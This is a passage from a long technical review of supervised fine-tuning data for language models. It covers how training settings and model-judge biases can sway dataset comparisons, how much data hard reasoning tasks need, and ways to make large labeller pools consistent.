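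Language models wrote most of the answers in each pool, and in the second pool the only such model was ChatGPT. Random selection was hard to beat, even though it leaves the mix of styles in a pool almost unchanged. But none of the six methods aims for a uniform style, so a method that does might have done better.

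## Could training settings or judges have produced the result?

How researchers train on a dataset and how they compare the resulting models can each change which dataset looks better. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, showed this for training settings. They used two datasets of 1,000 examples each, LIMA's and the longest answers in Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues had found that the Alpaca set was better.

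### Sixteen ways to train on the same data

Moon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on each dataset. They tried two values for each of four settings:

- the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters;
- the schedule by which the learning rate changes during training;
- the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each update;
- the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

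That makes 16 combinations. For each one, GPT-4o compared the two trained models on three sets of test prompts.

Moon and colleagues list five combinations in which the longest Alpaca answers came out ahead with Llama-2-7B, and two in which LIMA did. A researcher who tried only one combination could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

The settings also made a large difference within a single dataset. On one test set of 180 prompts, a model trained on LIMA with the first combination beat one trained with the twelfth by 146 wins to 27. The effect of poor settings also depended on the dataset. The sixteenth combination, one of the two that favoured LIMA, lost to the first by 109 to 61 on LIMA but by 145 to 30 on the longest Alpaca answers.

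Some of the reversals between datasets may be chance, since two equally good models could easily differ by 20 wins on 180 prompts, but a margin of 146 to 27 is too large to be chance.

Llama-2-7B did best with a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 256 and 15 passes through the training data. Of the ten earlier studies that Moon and colleagues list for this model and 1,000 examples, seven used three passes, which did much worse than 15 with the other settings unchanged. Mistral also generally did better with 15 passes, but its best combination of settings was different. With the longest Alpaca answers, the eleventh combination beat the first by 129 to 45 for Mistral but lost to it by 96 to 75 for Llama-2-7B. Copying settings from a study of another base model is therefore risky.

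Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. They write that the longest Alpaca answers are still arguably better than LIMA by that standard. They say explicitly that they don't dispute Zhao and colleagues' result, but they object to choosing one combination of settings without justification.

### Equal passes mean unequal training

Moon and colleagues' two datasets are the same size, so each combination gave both the same number of updates. A comparison between a small dataset and a large one can't keep both passes and updates equal. With N examples, a batch size of B and E passes, the number of updates is

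$$U = E \times \left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, because the last batch of each pass may be incomplete. With a batch size of 64, the numbers are:

| Examples | Updates per pass | Updates in 3 passes | Updates in 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 48 | 240 |
| 52,000 | 813 | 2,439 | 12,195 |

After three passes over its data, the model trained on 52,000 examples has had about 51 times as many updates as the model trained on 1,000. The second model would need about 152 passes over its data to match that number. Stopping the first model after 48 updates to match the second would train it on only 3,072 examples, or 6% of its data.

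The number of training passes can favour either dataset. Three passes over each will probably leave the model trained on the small dataset undertrained, which makes a win for that dataset more impressive. But if researchers tune the number of passes for their own small dataset and use a default for the large one, they favour the small one.

The choice of rule can decide the result even when the small dataset is no more consistent than the large one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) took random subsets of one pool, each contained in the next larger one. In one experiment, they trained the base model Olmo3-7B on long maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B, one example per update. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA.

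| Examples | Passes | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 | 22.1% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5% |
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6% |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1% |

Training on 400 examples beat training on 1,600 when the number of updates was equal, but lost by more than nine points when the number of passes was equal. In another experiment, which used a general pool of reasoning data, training on 1,600 examples 32 times gave an average accuracy of 39%, compared with 17% for training on 51,200 examples once. If researchers had chosen those 1,600 examples for their uniform style, they might well have attributed the higher accuracy to style.

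Much of the benefit of repetition seems to come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for a single pass ended 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, while those trained for 32 passes ended about 89%. A model that doesn't finish can't give a final answer. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't train on the 51,200 examples for more than one pass, so their results don't show that a small dataset beats a large one when both get enough training. They chose the learning rate using the large dataset, though, which should have favoured that dataset.

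More passes over the training data don't always help. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with larger datasets, four passes were worse than the better of one or two in all 12 comparisons. In ten of the 12, four passes also led to lower scores than one pass on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Those experiments trained models for narrow tasks such as customer support, and much of the evidence is loss on unseen answers, which can get worse while people's ratings improve. Still, no standard number of passes would make every comparison fair.

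### How a judge can create a consistency effect

If a model judge is biased towards one style, it will favour a dataset written entirely in that style over a mixed one, even if consistency has no effect on what the model learns. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect could be. The researchers altered all of one model's answers to a standard set of test questions, one type of change at a time, and had GPT-4o mini compare them with a fixed rival's answers. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making their tone obnoxiously sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

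Suppose a third of a labeller pool writes as tersely as those compressed answers, and a model trained on the pool's work reproduces the mix. It would score roughly 21% lower than a model trained only on the fuller answers, because the judge penalises terseness. The drop could be mistaken for an effect of inconsistency, but a model trained only on the terse answers would be perfectly consistent and still score 63% lower than the one trained on the fuller answers.

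Feuer and colleagues also found that a judge and objective tests ranked two training datasets differently: the Tülu mixture and Magpie, which was generated by a language model. The model trained on Tülu scored higher on world knowledge (25.5 to 23.6), instruction following (43.8 to 36.6) and safety (50.6 to 43.9), all measured against known answers. The judge scored the model trained on Magpie higher, by 18.0 to 4.3. Across the datasets they studied, size was the strongest predictor of results on the objective tests, but not of the judge's scores.

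### Measured biases of judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how layout and length affect five models' judgments. In one set of pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In another set, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other. For example, a judge that chose Markdown 80% of the time and plain prose 4% of the time would score +0.76.

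| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the Markdown pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time. That is a gap of at least 16 percentage points, though the human sample is small.

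Moon and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge. It was nearly neutral on both tests, so these two biases probably don't explain their reversals. *SCAR* used an older Llama 3 model. If that model had the same biases as its successor, length control would not have corrected its preference for Markdown.

The biases also change as new models replace old ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the better of two answers was padded, all five switched to the worse one significantly more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A dataset of long answers that did well with a judge from 2023 might therefore do less well with a current one. The paper didn't test formatting, so current judges may or may not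 still prefer Markdown.

### Judges that prefer their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that a judge's preferences can carry over to training data. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against one another.

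Let s be a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and r its win rate when the other student's teacher is. The student's advantage with its own teacher is

$$\frac{s - m}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{s + r}{2}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this over the two students. If both students win 60% of the time with their own teacher and 40% with the other, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

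Style explains part of this bias. In a follow-up test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the content. This lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. When the researchers replaced some of the machine-written training answers with human ones, the bias shrank in proportion. A developer who mixes human answers into machine-written data could therefore see the model's win rate fall even if the model is just as helpful.

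This bias is too small to explain *SCAR*'s results on open questions, where the win rate nearly tripled. But the leakage score measures only differences between judges, so it would not detect a preference for machine-like writing over human writing that every judge shared.

The evidence for such a shared preference is mixed. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge strongly favoured machine-written stories, and its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong preference for machine-rewritten text when a model judged the relevance of search results. Judging relevance depends less on taste than judging creativity does, and judging answers to the open questions used to compare assistants probably falls somewhere in between.

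### Which results depend on a judge

The main comparisons differ in how exposed they are to these two problems.

| Comparison | Measured by | Same number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| *SCAR*: rewritten or human coding answers | Executed code | Yes |
| *SCAR*: selected or random coding answers | Executed code | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues: familiar or unfamiliar paraphrases | Benchmark answers | Yes |
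| *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*: one teacher or four | Benchmark answers | No, but equal updates |
| *LIMA*: its 1,000 examples or Alpaca's 52,000 | Human raters and GPT-4 | No |
| Zhao and colleagues: longest 1,000 Alpaca answers or all 52,000 | Human raters and model judges | No |
| Zhao and colleagues: longest 1,000 Alpaca answers or LIMA | Model judges | Yes |
| *LIMA*: filtered or unfiltered answers | Model judge | Yes |
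| *SCAR*: rewritten or human answers to LIMA's prompts | Model judge | Yes |
| *SCAR*: 5,000 or 320,000 examples for OLMo | Model judge | No |

The objection about judges mostly doesn't apply to the evidence for familiarity, which comes from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. It applies more to the evidence for consistency, which relies heavily on a single model judge for open questions. *SCAR*'s coding results are therefore the best support for consistency, but training settings could still have affected them. Moon and colleagues found that changing the settings can reverse the ranking of equal-sized datasets, so human coding answers might catch up with rewritten ones at a different learning rate or after more passes over the data.

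Benchmark scores also depend on format. Kopiczko and colleagues' models had to put the final answer in a box so that a program could find it. A model trained on mixed layouts could lose marks by putting a correct answer in the wrong place, but this inconsistency would be a real drawback only for users who need a fixed format.

Human raters avoid the preferences peculiar to model judges, but they have biases of their own. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, people favoured longer responses by 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for model judges. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, mainly because they were clearer. If users share this preference, developers have good reason to train on polished answers, but the benefit comes from the polish, not from the answers' similarity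 to one another.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite each of the longest Alpaca answers, and suggested that it might add detail or bullet points. Averaged over three base models, training on the rewritten answers won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA and lost 20.2%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the human evaluation didn't include the rewritten answers. The rewriting probably made the answers more uniform, better organised and closer to the kind GPT-4 rates highly all at once. With only a model as judge, it is hard to separate the effects of these changes.

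## Which abilities still need large and varied data?

A model can learn to answer like an assistant without getting better at solving hard problems. Comparisons of open-ended answers mostly measure whether it answers like an assistant, while tests with known answers mostly measure problem solving. A dataset can therefore look large enough in the comparisons and be far too small to improve the test scores.

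### Different tests, different winners

Jha, Havens and colleagues found this in *LIMIT* (2023), soon after LIMA appeared. They fine-tuned two open base models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned each model on one of MosaicML's Instruct datasets, which have 59,300 and 56,200 examples and mostly short, factual answers. They then scored the models on 34 benchmarks, including MMLU, and had GPT-4 compare their answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

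On the benchmarks, the models trained on LIMA did better than the base models but worse than those trained on the full Instruct datasets. But GPT-4 ranked the LIMA models above the Instruct models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model to one of the same size trained only on LIMA.

| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of Instruct (5,000 for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 40.9% | 20.5% |
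| All of Instruct | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| LIMA plus the random part of Instruct | 65.1% | 46.7% |

Random subsets of the Instruct datasets did about as well on the benchmarks as the full datasets, so the results don't show that a model needs 50,000 examples. The kind of task seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. For example, MPT-30B trained on LIMA was furthest behind on reading comprehension, which makes up a large part of the MPT-30B Instruct dataset. The Instruct examples probably taught the model to give short answers to questions about a passage, which fits Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis quite well.

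Combining LIMA with the random subset of Instruct brought the benchmark scores close to those of the full Instruct datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, the combination clearly beat LIMA alone for the smaller model and narrowly lost to it for the larger one. LIMA's answers run to several paragraphs, while Instruct's are usually shorter than one. Mixing these very different styles did little if any harm, perhaps because the prompts made it clear which style to use. Prompts would indicate the style less clearly in a labeller pool where different people answer the same kinds of prompt.

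Jha and colleagues trained each model only once. They also noticed that the models trained on LIMA wrote longer answers with more bullet points, which GPT-4 may have preferred regardless of content.

### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured what happens when a model gets more examples of a single task. They did the work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in demand for training data. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, and fitted the formula

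$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Multiplying the number of examples by ten multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), so a smaller b means that more data helps more. The last column below is calculated from the fitted values for Llama-3-8B.

| Task | Training set | Examples available | b | Relative gain from ten times the data |
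|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GSM8K | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions that need several steps | SubQA | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following exact instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following exact instructions | Dolly | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

For school maths, a is 19.47, so the formula gives 36% accuracy with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. It can't hold beyond about 280,000 examples, where it reaches 100%. The value of more data also depends on the base model. Llama-2-7B, a weaker model, has a relative gain of 38% on coding from ten times the data.

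Training on Dolly, whose answers were written by many people, improved instruction following more slowly than training on Conifer did. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, since Conifer's are full of precise constraints like those in the test, IFEval, while Dolly's have none. Inconsistent writing could also be a reason.

Some of the gain may come from longer training. The researchers always made three passes over the data, with larger batches for larger datasets, so the 8-billion-parameter model had 150 updates with 100 maths examples and about 1,400 with 7,500. Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the smaller dataset more often would have narrowed the gap.

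### Format improves first

To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from four versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model and models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. GPT-4o labelled each wrong answer for errors in format, reasoning and, in maths, arithmetic, and an answer could have more than one kind of error. The required format was a chain of smaller questions and answers, followed by the final result.

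Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The pattern was the same in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The total number of mistakes also correlated more closely with reasoning errors (an r² of 0.98 for maths) than with format errors (0.93), but with only four models to compare, that difference is too small to mean much. The levelling-off of format errors is better evidence.

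The maths and multi-step datasets each used one template throughout, and the models still kept improving with more examples. This result applies to a fixed template, which is simpler than an assistant's whole manner of writing.

The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA and compared it with models trained on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o judged the answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

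| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On school maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got far fewer answers right. The GSM8K answers are terse calculations, while LIMA's style looks more helpful. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that 1,000 general demonstrations were enough for maths.

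### Can fine-tuning add more than format?

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether models could use facts that were missing from their pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023 and wrote questions that took more than one step to answer. For example, to name the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023, the model had to identify Miley Cyrus and then name Billy Ray Cyrus.

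When the prompt included the relevant event, the Llama-3-8B base model answered 34% of these questions correctly, a version trained on LIMA answered 48%, and a version trained on multi-step questions answered 71%. Learning to behave like an assistant seems to explain some of the improvement, but practice with this kind of reasoning added considerably more. The training questions contained nothing about the new events, so they must have improved how the model used information.

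It is harder to say whether practice creates a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. A base model may be able to reason in several steps but rarely do so without further training. In either case, a developer has to supply enough examples of the task.

### Measuring how much a model still has to learn

Zhou and colleagues never defined how little fine-tuning would count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the information needed to adapt a model to a task. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let P be a computer program that can use them. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is

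$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that pretrained models make many complex tasks achievable with short programs.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built programs of three kinds and took the shortest that reached each score. The first kind puts instructions or examples in the prompt, the second contains a small training set and fine-tunes the model on it, and the third stores adjustments to the model's parameters. Their lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist.

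Programs that contain training data compress it using the model's own predictions. A token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the length of a compressed answer is its SFT loss in bits. Familiar answers therefore take less space. Answers in a consistent style should too, because the model is updated as it goes and gets better at predicting later answers in the same style.

On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the base model Olmo3-32B to reach 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, raised Olmo3-32B's score only to 78.4%. The smaller SmolLM3's score levelled off only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes.

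These results support the idea that a pretrained model can already do much of what a task requires. They also explain how Zhou and colleagues could get good results with 1,000 examples while Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady gains from more. A little information can improve a score a lot at first, but the last few points can take much more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this argument, which is why they include the target score in their definition.

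But the new definition doesn't support the claim that a small dataset is enough for the best performance. It also sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, so the hypothesis is now a matter of degree and difficult to refute. The researchers count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A developer might have to collect and test thousands of examples to find the few that belong in a 545-byte program.

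They also compared base models with the same models after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The post-trained models needed only about 10,000 bits to come close to their best scores. Post-training therefore seems to make existing abilities much easier to use, but the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the effect may come from practice on very similar problems.

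### A thousand reasoning examples or a million?

Two datasets from 2025, s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) and LIMO (Ye and colleagues), applied LIMA's approach to difficult reasoning problems, using about 1,000 carefully chosen examples each. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset, OpenThoughts3, with 850,000 maths, 250,000 coding and 100,000 science examples. They report that it outperforms s1.1 (a later version of s1), LIMO and several larger datasets across a range of training sizes.

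The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, improved with OpenThoughts3.

| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (2023–24 problems) | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |

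Training on twelve times as much data hardly improved the model's scores on MATH500, where it was already close to 90%, or on the science questions in GPQA. But the extra data added more than 12 points on each AIME test and about 21 on coding. Learning to solve the hardest maths and coding problems evidently takes far more examples than learning to answer in a consistent style.

Comparing OpenThoughts3 with s1.1 or LIMO doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in how the researchers produced the answers. Comparisons between smaller and larger versions of OpenThoughts3 are better evidence, although more examples probably also meant more training updates.

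The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. Guha and colleagues had the teacher answer each question 16 times, so the 1.2 million answers cover only roughly 75,000 questions. In smaller tests with 31,600 science examples, after removing exact duplicates, 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions gave an average score of 36.2, and one answer to each of 31,600 questions gave 35.0. The smaller set of questions worked at least as well, which is encouraging for developers who have few good questions, though the tests covered only maths, code and science.

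### Does mixing sources of questions hurt?

Guha and colleagues also tested whether questions should come from many sources. They trained the same model on questions from each source separately and ranked the sources by the model's scores. They then built datasets of 31,600 examples, drawing equally from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources. DeepSeek-R1 wrote every answer, regardless of where the question came from.

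The table shows average scores on eight maths, coding and science tests. It also gives the average score of the same sources used alone, calculated from the published results.

| Number of sources | Coding questions, mixed | Same sources alone | Maths questions, mixed | Same sources alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
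| 8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

The researchers conclude that using at most two sources works best. For coding questions, two sources beat 16 by about five points. In science, two sources scored 33.7 and the widest mixture scored 30.8. In maths, the single best source scored highest, but eight sources beat two.

Much of the decline comes from adding worse questions. The 16 coding sources averaged 35.3 when used alone, and their mixture scored slightly higher, at 36.4, so mixing did no visible harm to coding beyond bringing in lower-quality sources. In maths, the mixtures scored below the average of their sources, particularly with two sources, where the gap was 3.5 points. Perhaps 0.5 to 1.1 points of these differences could be chance, since the two columns in the first row differ by that much despite using the same single source.

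One model wrote all the answers in this experiment, so the results have little bearing on labellers who write differently. They do show that variety in prompts harms performance if it means accepting poor ones. They cannot show the effect of leaving out whole kinds of task, because all the tests were in maths, coding and science. A model could score well on those without learning to draft a letter or decline a dangerous request, and LIMA's model sometimes failed to decline such requests.

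### How large are current datasets?

Recent open recipes use far more SFT data than LIMA did. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The team calls SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for the original developer's finished version, though it was 5.7 points behind on GPQA. They didn't compare their dataset with a smaller one, so these scores don't show that nine million examples were necessary.

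Developers also use large datasets for small models. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone, trained on about 3.16 million SFT examples. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports 939,000 examples for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, and over 40 million for the data NVIDIA released for its Llama-Nemotron models, though NVIDIA's figure covers all of post-training. Some developers count tokens instead. The developers of the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used about 874 million tokens of instruction data.

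| Recipe | SFT examples | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | Public websites, an existing task collection and the researchers |
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | Mixed collection, filtered by a model judge |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | One teacher model |
| MNN-Pocket | 3.16 million | Public datasets, plus 116,600 new synthetic examples |
| Rufus-Air | 9.01 million | 17 public datasets, many with machine-written answers |

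OpenThoughts3 contains no human-written answers. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human writing either, but some of the public datasets they reused may contain human answers. Such datasets often combine human and machine writing from earlier projects, so it is rarely possible to count the human answers exactly.

Developers may use millions of examples because the examples are cheap to generate or already available, so these numbers don't show how many are needed. Xia and colleagues' results with random samples suggest that much of a large general pool can be redundant. But the steady gains on hard maths and coding are a good reason to keep adding relevant examples.

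### Large datasets can still be uniform

A dataset can give a model more problems to learn from without becoming more mixed in style if the same writer answers the added prompts. QwQ-32B wrote all 1.2 million answers in OpenThoughts3. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT dataset in which one open teacher model wrote the coding examples that make up about 30% of the tokens.

Rufus-Air's dataset is less uniform, since its answers come from at least ten models, including several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. The good results suggest that mixing answers from different models is tolerable at this scale, but Chang and colleagues didn't train a version on answers from a single model for comparison.

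Size and variety are much harder to separate when humans write the answers. The InstructGPT labellers wrote an average of about 320 demonstrations each, and at that rate 9.01 million answers would take about 28,000 people.

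## Can a large pool be made consistent, and what is lost if it is?

A developer who needs tens of thousands of human answers has to employ many writers. The developer can reduce the differences between them by giving them a style guide, rewriting their answers afterwards, tagging each answer with its source, or giving less weight to unreliable writers. These methods solve different problems, and some also remove variety worth keeping.

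### Style guides and training

A style guide is meant to prevent inconsistency before it enters the data. OpenAssistant and OpenAI both gave their writers guidelines, but neither trained a second model on answers written without guidelines, so nobody can tell from their reports how much the guidelines helped. If Meta's vendors all had the same instructions, those instructions didn't prevent marked differences between the models trained on different vendors' data.

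A developer can test whether a guide has made labellers write alike by having several of them answer the same prompts and checking whether a classifier can tell who wrote each answer. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on existing data in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. Four annotators had read pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision in their own words. The best classifier named the right annotator from a single decision and explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it saw an average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

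The classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for the inconsistency term in the loss, the mutual information between labeller and answer. With n equally productive labellers and an error rate of e, Fano's inequality states that

$$I(K; Y \mid x) \ge \log_2 n - h(e) - e \log_2 (n-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For four annotators and an error rate of 43.5%, the minimum is 0.32 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to identify one person in four. An effective style guide would push the classifier's accuracy down towards 25%. A low score wouldn't prove that the guide had worked, though, because a better classifier might still tell the writers apart.

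Some of the annotators' habits in this data would be easy to standardise. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used the first person and words such as "may" and "might". But the annotators also differed in how much evidence they wanted before agreeing that one sentence implied another, and a rule about that would change their decisions as well as their prose.

### Rewriting every answer in one voice

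A language model can do the rewriting cheaply, so it doesn't depend on labellers following instructions. In *SCAR*, rewriting improved the trained model when the dataset was small. The main danger is that the rewriter changes the content, as GPT-3.5 did with the answer about FIFA. An automatic check can catch many bad rewrites of algebra solutions, but no such check exists for most advice on cooking or grief.

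A single rewriter also tends to make the same kind of mistake throughout the dataset. Errors by different labellers can partly cancel out when the trained model usually gives its most likely answer, but an error the rewriter repeats becomes the most likely answer.

Reviewers can limit the risk by comparing a random sample of rewrites with the originals. If they find no new errors in 300 rewrites, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In a dataset of 10,000 answers, that still allows for up to 100 new errors. It would also be sensible to have the rewriter leave code, figures and refusals unchanged, since small changes to these can matter a lot.

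### Telling the model who wrote what

A developer can also leave the answers unchanged and tag each one with its source. The model learns a separate distribution for each tag, which removes the inconsistency term from the loss. The developer then chooses one tag at inference.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, used this method on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 had written the answers in about 6,000 of them and GPT-3.5 the rest. The tag was simply a different name for the speakers in the conversation, depending on which model had answered. With c for the source, the training loss was

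$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_{c_i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, c_i)$$

where the weight w was 1 for GPT-4's conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5's. After training, the model always received the GPT-4 tag.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-2-13B with and without the tags and the weights. The table shows average win rates against older OpenAI models on three sets of test prompts.

| Conversations | Source tags | Extra weight on GPT-4 | Average win rate |
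|---|---|---|---|
| All 70,000 | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| All 70,000 | Yes | No | 74.0% |
| All 70,000 | No | Yes | 60.5% |
| All 70,000 | No | No | 52.7% |
| 6,000 by GPT-4 | No | Not applicable | 64.5% |
| 64,000 by GPT-3.5 | No | Not applicable | 42.8% |

Tags raised the win rate by 17 to 21 points, far more than the weights did. In theory, weights should matter less once the data have tags. Without tags, weighting raises GPT-4's share of the mixture, counted by conversation, from about 9% to 48%. With tags, each source has its own distribution, and an ideal model would learn the same two distributions whatever the weights.

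Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations to GPT-4's without tags lowered the win rate from 64.5% to 52.7%, but adding them with tags raised it to at least 74.0%. A developer with a mixed pool might therefore get more from tagging the weaker writers' answers than from discarding them.

Language models judged these comparisons, with GPT-4 itself judging two of the three sets, and they may have favoured a model that imitated GPT-4. But on a collection of standardised exams, which needed no judge, the tagged model scored higher on average than the base model, while the other fine-tuned models of its size scored lower. The bigger obstacle to applying the result to labellers is that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in skill as well as style, so the tags also separated good answers from worse ones.

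Tags would probably work less well for people than for sources. OpenChat had two sources with thousands of conversations each, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote an average of about five answers each. Chen and colleagues found that training one shared model with a tag for each of four annotators separated them much less clearly than giving each annotator a small set of extra parameters. Tags also work less well when labellers specialise. If Ben wrote all the cooking answers, the model has never seen a recipe in Anna's voice. Tags for a few broad styles, such as terse or chatty, would give the model more examples of each, especially if the developer assigned topics to labellers at random.

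### Estimating each writer's reliability

When the problem is careless labellers, the developer needs to know whose work to trust. REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, estimates this during fine-tuning without any correct answers to compare with. It applies to questions with K possible answers, and treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\tilde{y} \mid x, i) = \beta_i \, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

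Here ỹ is the label that annotator i gave, and β_i is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts β and the model's parameters together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Accurate labels follow patterns that the model can learn from the questions, so annotators whose labels fit those patterns get a high β.

An annotator's expertise then determines how strongly each label influences the model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the label's pull on the model shrinks to a fraction

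$$\frac{\beta_i \, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\beta_i \, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x) + (1 - \beta_i)/K}$$

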